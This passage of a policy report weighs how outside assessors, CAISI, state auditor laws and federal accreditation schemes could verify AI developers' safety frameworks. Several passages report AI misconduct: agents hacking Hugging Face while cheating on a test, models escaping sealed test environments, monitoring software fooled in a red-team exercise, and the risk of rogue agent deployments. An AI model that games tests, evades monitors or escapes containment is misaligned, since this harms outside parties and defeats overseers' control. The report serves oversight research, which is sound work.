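The case for using CAISI is strongest on questions that have the same answer for every buyer, such as whether Larkfield's threshold is too high. One expert team could answer them for all three agencies, though any mistake it made would affect all three.

A more serious objection is that the review could damage the testing CAISI already does. Developers currently give CAISI unreleased models, often without safeguards, knowing that it can't punish them. If Larkfield could lose three federal contracts over an unfavourable finding, its lawyers might tell it to share less. The company could delay access until just before release, or supply only the version with safeguards on. The government would then lose some of its best information about what new models can do.

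Companies seem to care about this. OpenAI has urged administration officials to preserve CAISI's power, and analysts told Hindustan Times that developers might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would slow them down. H.R. 9363 would protect the present arrangement by barring any government from using what a company shares with CAISI to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether ending a contract counts as regulation, but a company that lost one would have good reason to argue that it does.

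The events of June 2026 offer a weak test of the objection. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Financial Express still listed Anthropic among the centre's partners in August, so cooperation apparently survived this severe action. But CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the action, so the episode doesn't show how companies would behave if CAISI's findings regularly lost them business.

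The best reply is that a contractor's cooperation would no longer be voluntary. Larkfield's contract would require it to open its records, and it would lose the sale if it refused. But a developer could still refuse to cooperate with CAISI if it had no federal contracts, or if its contracts brought in too little money to be worth the scrutiny. Larkfield itself could withhold an experimental model that it had no plans to sell to the government, unless the contract covered that too.

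CAISI could reduce the damage by using different staff for voluntary testing and contract reviews and barring the two groups from sharing results. Companies would have to trust that rule, and CAISI would have to repeat some tests. CAISI could also approve Larkfield's framework while another of its teams had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. That arrangement would be hard to defend after a serious cyberattack. It would be better for the contract to require Larkfield to give the reviewer any government test result that bears on its framework, even if this made Larkfield more cautious about volunteering for tests.

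Voluntary access would be a poor basis for reviewing whether a company has followed its safety framework, because a company that had broken its commitments could withhold the emails that proved it.

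## What can paid outside assessors do, and what have they done so far?

Private assessors need developers' cooperation too, but a few have already seen internal records as well as models. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity and SecureBio in biological dangers. Large firms are also entering the field, and Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture. AVERI, a newer body, works on how to audit AI companies. Miles Brundage of AVERI is the lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

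### Mostly tests of models

Most of this work is capability evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders given non-public information by developers generally used it to test what a model could do or, increasingly, how it tended to behave. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release, and Apollo Research checked it for deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Assessors like these could tell an agency whether Larkfield's model is above its cyber threshold.

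Reviews of a developer's risk report, in which the company sets out its evidence that the danger from its models is low, are much rarer. METR has published at least three reviews of Anthropic's reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Even Anthropic doesn't get an outside review every time. A trust that helps govern the company can request one, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not yet done so for the August 2026 report.

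Audits of whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks barely exist. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outsiders assessing an AI company's internal processes. METR has since done something fairly close. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

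That exercise tested whether a safeguard works. A reviewer checking adherence would also need to find out whether Anthropic had promised that safeguard, when it was in place, and who had approved any exceptions.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's May 2026 review illustrates what an outsider can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. A model able to do research by itself could greatly speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, but Anthropic said Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace even its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

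According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR began work on 6 March and gave Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April. Its small team received the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. The team could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

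METR found serious problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the most reassuring answer on the form.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this.

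METR also found a gap in the reasoning. If AI ran all of a company's experiments while people chose the research direction, it would not have fully replaced the researchers, but it could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but didn't think Anthropic's evidence established this. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use.

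This resembles part of an adequacy review. Anthropic used the survey to help decide whether the model had reached the AI research threshold for ASL-4, one of the safety levels in its framework. A contracting officer who read only the risk report would have learned that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but METR could see how Anthropic had arrived at that statement.

But METR could draw on evidence from the public's use of Anthropic's model. An assessor wouldn't have that kind of evidence if an agency wanted a verdict on Larkfield's model before release. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information.

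Anthropic's argument assumed that AI research would become automatable before research in areas such as biological weapons or hacking, and METR lacked the expertise to investigate that assumption. METR also saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

### A review of four companies

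METR attempted a broader assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow substantially in the coming months.

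The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the terms of the Opus 4.6 review. However, until a company approved the release of its own non-public information, it could have withdrawn without METR disclosing that. So a reader can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

METR acknowledged other compromises. It needs good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though an agency choosing among bidders would want them.

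A contract could fix some of this. Larkfield couldn't quietly withdraw if its contract required it to complete the review, and the agency could demand a private report ranking the bidders even if the public version didn't rank them.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance can be used to compare such reviews. The table applies these levels to Larkfield's promise to test its safeguards before release. The last column gives Brundage and colleagues' view in January 2026.

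| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could say about Larkfield | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, from the outside; written statements; a few internal documents | Larkfield's documents show no glaring breach of its promise | Now |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; release checklists and decision records; staff in several departments | Larkfield tested the safeguards before this release | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
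| 3: high | Several years | Every model, process and relevant decision, with continuous monitoring | Larkfield has very probably not hidden a major model or an untested release | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and surprise inspections by several teams | Larkfield kept its promise, even if it was trying to deceive the auditor | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

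The paper counts METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest level 1 audits. An auditor at that level could catch a contradiction between Larkfield's framework and its paperwork, but would largely have to accept Larkfield's word that the paperwork matched what its staff did.

A useful adherence review therefore starts at level 2. One of the paper's sample findings at that level is that the company followed its "release gate", its conditions for releasing a model. The auditor would repeat some of Larkfield's tests to check that it ran them as described, and compare the tested model with the one its customers use.

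Even then, the auditor would have to assume that Larkfield wasn't actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled were typical. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. At Larkfield, the riskier product could be the military's version.

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It argues that private organisations should do most of the auditing under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and because this avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. The argument seems plausible given CAISI's budget and its trouble keeping directors. But many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo and AVERI,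 so they have an interest in who gets the work.

### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026 the leading developers promised to accept more outside scrutiny. That summer OpenAI had disclosed that its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders could not have caught this by testing the final version of a model, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

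An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

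OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

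Of the four assignments, Transluce's is the closest to a framework review. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI judging whether the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anyone reviewing whether a framework is adequate would need to make the same judgment about the tests behind its thresholds. But none of the four appears to include checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework.

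The access is also narrower than an employee's. OpenAI will limit Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. It will also choose which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

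One of those terms would matter a great deal in an adherence review. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Suppose an engineer told an assessor that Larkfield had released its model before the safeguard tests ended. Under similar rules, the assessor would need a dated record or Larkfield's confirmation to publish that.

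Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An assessor who relied on interviews at such a company would have to allow for that fear.

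### The White House Accord

The federal government has encouraged this demand without requiring anything by law. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an external auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole system.

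The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore hire a different assessor to do a different job. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A federal contract could still bind Microsoft if it wanted the sale.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set deadlines. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then.

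This order is awkward because an auditor hired in December might start work before the company has settled the standards it is supposed to meet. The deadline also applies only to hiring an auditor, and finishing an audit at the second assurance level would take months.

An Accord audit overlaps with an adherence review, since both involve checking whether a company's controls work. But a company with effective controls could still break a promise in its framework, for instance by skipping a required approval. An agency could use an Accord audit as evidence, though it would also need to ask the auditor to check whether the company kept its promises.

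### Are there enough qualified assessors?

Brundage and colleagues counted only a small number of specialised private evaluators in January 2026. In October, CNBC still described a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, with unsettled funding. Demand has grown much faster than supply, and the same evaluators keep appearing. METR, for example, worked with all four companies in its spring assessment, now has assignments at Anthropic and OpenAI, and has investigated the Hugging Face incident.

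Security specialists disagree about how much such small teams can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that METR's six people at Anthropic will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's documents and will see "one slice of one company's output". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic and hopes the practice will become standard. Both could be right, because six people can learn a great deal about one question, as METR's smaller reviews suggest, but can't vouch for an entire company.

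If each of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored received one review a year as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, the work would occupy only about 24 people full-time. However, Apollo is investigating only one kind of danger, and a framework usually covers several, along with security and the company's decision-making. Three or four teams per company would require about 72 to 96 people, many of whom would need skills that are scarce even at the leading AI companies.

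Auditors from other industries could help with records and interviews, but not with judging a hacking test. The specialist groups can judge such a test but would need help with records and interviews, so an adherence review would probably need a consortium, with one organisation responsible for the verdict.

Assessors also need to be competent at running tests. Tom's Guide reported that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations. The account does not identify who set up the environments, so the failures can't simply be blamed on outside assessors. But they show that a badly configured test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. An agency should ask any assessor that tests Larkfield's model for hacking ability how it will contain the model and who will check the arrangements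 before the test begins.

The supply of qualified assessors could grow quickly now that developers are offering work. Accenture's arrival is one sign of growth, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. For now, though, there are probably only enough assessors to test the leading models and do a few deep reviews a year. If the government required an adherence audit of every frontier contractor in 2027, many contractors would probably get a quick document check from people who had never audited an AI company.

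## How are assessors accredited, and has accreditation worked in federal contracting?

Accreditation is meant to keep out unqualified assessors. An agency that receives a report on Larkfield can't easily tell whether a competent team wrote it, so it relies on another body that has examined the team. The federal government already relies on accredited assessors when it buys cloud services and military goods, with mixed results. California passed laws in September 2026 that apply the idea to people who audit AI.

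### The chain behind a certificate

First, someone writes the standard that a company must meet. An accreditation body then examines the organisations that want to assess companies against that standard, reading their procedures, checking their staff's qualifications and watching them at work. An accredited assessor examines the company and issues a report or certificate, which a buyer or regulator relies on. If the assessor's work is poor, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its approval.

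The chain can fail at any point. If the standard is weak, even an excellent assessor can only tell an agency that Larkfield meets a weak standard. If the accreditation body is careless, the agency may trust an assessor that doesn't understand the standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for most of the accreditation chain. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to be impartial and competent and to keep checking the assessors they have approved. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including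 what their auditors must know about AI.

So Larkfield could already hire an accredited body to certify how it manages AI. A certificate would be some evidence that Larkfield assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no threshold for hacking ability, so an agency couldn't learn from the certificate whether Larkfield's threshold was too high.

### California's two tiers

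California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create a compulsory register for AI auditors and a voluntary, more selective status above it.

The register comes from AB 1405. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a review of whether a developer does so would probably count if it was done to check compliance with that requirement. A review done only to enforce a federal contract might not count.

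To register, an auditor must give the state its business details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must cite the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The law does not require an examination or a trial audit, and the state must say on the register that a listing is not an endorsement.

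AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the necessary skills and sets rules on independence, but the state would probably learn that a team was incompetent only after someone complained. It could then investigate and remove the auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its standards for independence and competence, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them. The profession's rules also require competence, but they were not written for tests of an AI model's hacking ability.

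The law's requirements for the audit report are more useful to a framework reviewer. The auditor must say whether the company followed the internal safety standards that fall within the audit's scope. It must also list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access. If Larkfield refused to hand over its release logs, for example, the auditor would have to disclose that gap in its report to Larkfield. A federal agency would need its contract to guarantee that it also received the report.

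SB 813 creates the higher tier, for independent verification organisations (IVOs). To become one, an auditor has to convince California's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. Its application must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, taking into account failings such as misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

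The law leaves the precise criteria to the agency, which originally had until January 2028 to produce them. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved that deadline to 1 May 2027 in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). He also told the agency to set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027, more than a year early. The order did not bring forward the ban on unregistered audits, so an auditor could still work without registering throughout 2028.

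Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but SB 813 gives them a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have gone much further. One would have given a developer a complete defence in some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified its model. A later one would have let courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. Another version, described in an analysis for a California Assembly committee, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards for AI auditors to apply. The final law includes neither the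 legal protections nor the commission. The agency must identify and consider existing standards, which is difficult when few exist for judging a safety framework.

Evaluators have complained about the lack of standards. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

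Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether to require independent verification of developers' safety frameworks. Under the recommendations, released in November, the state would set baseline standards (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). IVOs would turn those standards into testing procedures and carry out continuing assessments (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Each IVO would need a state licence, which officials could revoke if the IVO lost its independence or technical expertise (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

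This divides the work better than current law does, because it leaves public officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the recommendations need legislation, and California's legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's earlier framework law inspired both Illinois's and New York's approaches to frontier AI. A developer may have to buy its first Illinois audit while registration in California is still optional.

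### Two federal precedents

FedRAMP and CMMC both use private assessors, but they give them different amounts of power.

| | FedRAMP | CMMC, where third-party assessment is required |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A cloud service | The systems on which a defence contractor holds sensitive unclassified information |
| Who writes the requirements | NIST writes the controls and FedRAMP chooses which apply | NIST wrote the 110 requirements and the Pentagon adopted them |
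| Who approves assessors | The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits them and FedRAMP recognises them | The Cyber AB, a private non-profit under contract to the Pentagon |
| Who hires the assessor | The cloud provider | The contractor |
| Who makes the decision | An official at each agency that uses the service | The assessor decides whether to issue a certificate, and the contracting officer checks for one |
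| Who can remove an assessor | The accreditor can withdraw accreditation and FedRAMP can withdraw recognition | The Cyber AB |

In the traditional FedRAMP process, a cloud provider finds a federal agency that wants its service and hires a recognised assessor. The assessor tests the service against a fixed set of controls (323 for a service that holds moderately sensitive data) and reports the weaknesses it finds. An official at the agency then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the official authorises the service, the provider must keep reporting on its security, and an assessor assesses it again every year.

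A second agency can then use the same evidence. Since December 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, although each agency still has to decide whether to accept the risk of using the service. Larkfield's three customers could likewise share one set of findings about its safeguard tests and still decide separately whether to use the model.

In a 2019 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 926 FedRAMP authorisations at 24 major agencies, up from 390 two years earlier. But 15 of the 24 agencies were also using cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP. In January 2024, GAO reported that authorisations had risen by about another 60% by April 2023. Agencies and providers still struggled with slow responses and a lack of resources, and providers had trouble finding an agency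 to sponsor them. Some also had difficulties with the assessors.

FedRAMP has therefore succeeded in getting agencies to reuse assessments, though less often than the government wanted. GAO's figures measure how much agencies used the programme, so they don't show whether authorised services suffered fewer breaches.

In March 2025 GSA began an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence and lets a provider apply without an agency sponsor. By that summer GSA had authorised more than 100 services in the fiscal year, over twice the previous year's total. Automated evidence would help with some parts of an adherence review, such as checking that Larkfield's filters are still running, but it would help less in finding out whether an executive had pressed the safety team to approve a release.

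CMMC still lets some contractors assess their own cybersecurity. Those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an authorised assessor, and the Pentagon's own specialists assess the few with the most sensitive work.

Before a private firm can become an authorised assessor, the Pentagon's assessment centre checks the firm's network, because the firm will hold information about its clients' weaknesses. The firm can then start work before it is fully accredited, but it must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, within 27 months.

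A contractor hires one of these firms to check its systems against the 110 requirements. A contractor that narrowly misses the full score may receive a conditional status and have 180 days to fix the remaining problems. A full certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must confirm compliance every year. The certificate can support bids for many military contracts. The Pentagon's own assessment centre can also examine the contractor, and its result overrides the private assessor's.

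The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2025 that the Pentagon had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessors. Nobody had set up a quality check to ensure that firms met every requirement before they were approved, so an unqualified firm could have assessed contractors with official approval. The programme had these weaknesses despite a detailed standard, a dedicated accreditation body and years of preparation.

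There may also be too few assessors. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need a third-party certificate. In autumn 2025 there were around 80 authorised assessment firms. At that number, each firm would have to complete roughly 320 assessments a year to assess every company once every three years. The Pentagon has tried to limit the pressure on assessors by phasing in the requirement. It began with self-assessments in November 2025 and scheduled wider use of third-party certificates from 10 November 2026, about seven years after it announced CMMC.

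It is too early to say whether CMMC has made contractors harder to hack. But if its assessors are competent, it has given contracting officers better evidence than a supplier's own assurances.

### What carries over to safety frameworks

Assessors in both programmes work from a settled list, an advantage that a framework scheme would lack. NIST breaks CMMC's 110 requirements into 320 smaller points to check. One requirement, for instance, is that certain users prove their identity in more than one way when they log in. Two competent teams should usually agree on whether a company does this, and an accreditor can watch a team make the check.

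Nobody has a comparable list for deciding whether Larkfield's cyber threshold is low enough. An accreditor could confirm that an assessor employs good hackers and keeps careful records, but would struggle to judge whether the assessor's conclusion was right. Accrediting assessors for adequacy reviews now could make their opinions look more reliable than they are.

Adherence reviews are easier to accredit because the reviewer can break Larkfield's promises into a list of specific controls, as Homewood and colleagues propose. But each company's list would be different and would change whenever the company revised its framework. An accreditor would therefore have to approve the assessor's methods for turning promises into controls, choosing samples and checking that Larkfield released the same model it tested.

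Accreditors could test this directly. Laboratories already take part in proficiency tests, in which several labs analyse the same sample and compare results. Organisations applying to review frameworks could all receive the same invented company file, with a missing approval and a safeguard test dated after release. An applicant that missed both should not review Larkfield. The same exercise could show how far assessors disagree about adequacy. If competent teams gave very different verdicts on the same threshold, officials would know that the standard needed more work before anyone relied on it.

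Temporary accreditation limited to adherence reviews, with an expiry date as in CMMC, seems better than either waiting for better standards or accrediting assessors as if the methods were settled. Waiting would avoid officially endorsing immature methods, but developers are already hiring outside assessors and Illinois will require audits from 2028, so agencies would be left to judge the assessors by reputation.

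A framework scheme might cover only a dozen or so companies, whereas CMMC has to reach tens of thousands. Federal experts could therefore observe many of the reviews in person and repeat part of the work, which would be a far stronger check than the Pentagon had on its assessors. But there would also be few assessors, so suspending one could leave several developers without a qualified replacement and their federal customers waiting. That would put the accreditor under pressure to overlook poor work.

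## Which conflicts of interest does each reviewer have?

An accredited assessor might know of a flaw in Larkfield's framework and still have a reason to leave it out of the report, because Larkfield is its client. Government officials don't depend on Larkfield for their income, but they have other conflicts of interest. An agency may want the model too much to examine it closely, and CAISI's director can lose the job by displeasing the White House.

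### How an assessor comes to depend on a developer

Larkfield can influence an outside assessor because it chooses and pays the assessor, decides what the assessor can see, and can hire a different one next time. It doesn't have to ask for a favourable report, because an assessor that wants more work knows that developers may avoid those known to be strict.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, and the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them altogether.

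Other industries have had the same problem for decades. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gathers research on what makes auditors lenient. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors went easier on companies they had inspected before. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell their customers were more likely to pass cars that failed the standard. In one notorious case, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts (Tech Policy Press, *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*). One study, however, found that the hope of selling other services didn't affect the quality of expert reports on takeovers. Still, a large consultancy that could sell a developer many other services probably has more at stake than a small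 non-profit.

A client can also shape an audit without anyone falsifying anything. Raji and colleagues describe two makers of AI hiring software that did this. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit, managed what the public heard about the results, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest. METR would need good relations with developers even if it charged them nothing, because they control access to the models it assesses. That control can also distort the findings directly. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis which found that audits by the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. OpenAI's right to choose which employees Apollo can talk to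 creates a similar risk.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing these incentives changes what auditors report is a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The state recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements cost to take, so auditors presumably skipped some of them.

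The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
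- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges re-checked, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

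The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants reacted most.

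Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but they didn't randomise that change separately. They also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for instance if auditors and re-checkers began to collude. The results convinced Gujarat to require random assignment from 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new rules also require re-checks.

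### What the trial can say about AI assessors

Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could serve one client, but neither measure kept them honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. This suggests that accreditation alone may not make AI assessors independent.

The Gujarat trial is not evidence that AI assessors file false reports. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator hardly used, whereas METR published detailed criticism of Anthropic's survey even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. A few well-known assessors have reputations to protect, which Duflo and colleagues accept can improve auditors' incentives. They add that American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator watching.

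An AI assessor's work would also be harder to re-check. A second team could look up the date of Larkfield's safeguard test or run the hacking test again, just as it can sample the same chimney, but it could not measure whether Larkfield's threshold is in the right place. If officials paid assessors for agreeing with a second panel on that question, assessors would have a reason to guess what the panel thought.

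Random assignment would also be harder in AI. The trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of specialist groups assess AI. Their skills differ, so a random draw could send biologists to examine Larkfield's hacking safeguards. An assessor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients, which would suit AI companies.

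Even an honest report may not change much by itself. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was likely to punish them. Larkfield would have less reason to improve its safeguards if it expected the agencies to buy its model whatever the assessor found.

### The agency that wants the product

An agency that reviews its own contractor has a conflict of interest because it has already decided it needs the company's product. The reviewer may work closely with the staff who have promised to have the model running by a deadline. A bad finding would delay that project and suggest that the agency had picked the wrong supplier.

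The agency can also have a reason to be too harsh. If it no longer wants to work with Larkfield, it could find that Larkfield has broken its framework and so avoid the costs of terminating the contract for convenience.

A buyer may also object to the safeguards themselves. In 2026, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude, though the dispute was not about thresholds in a safety framework.

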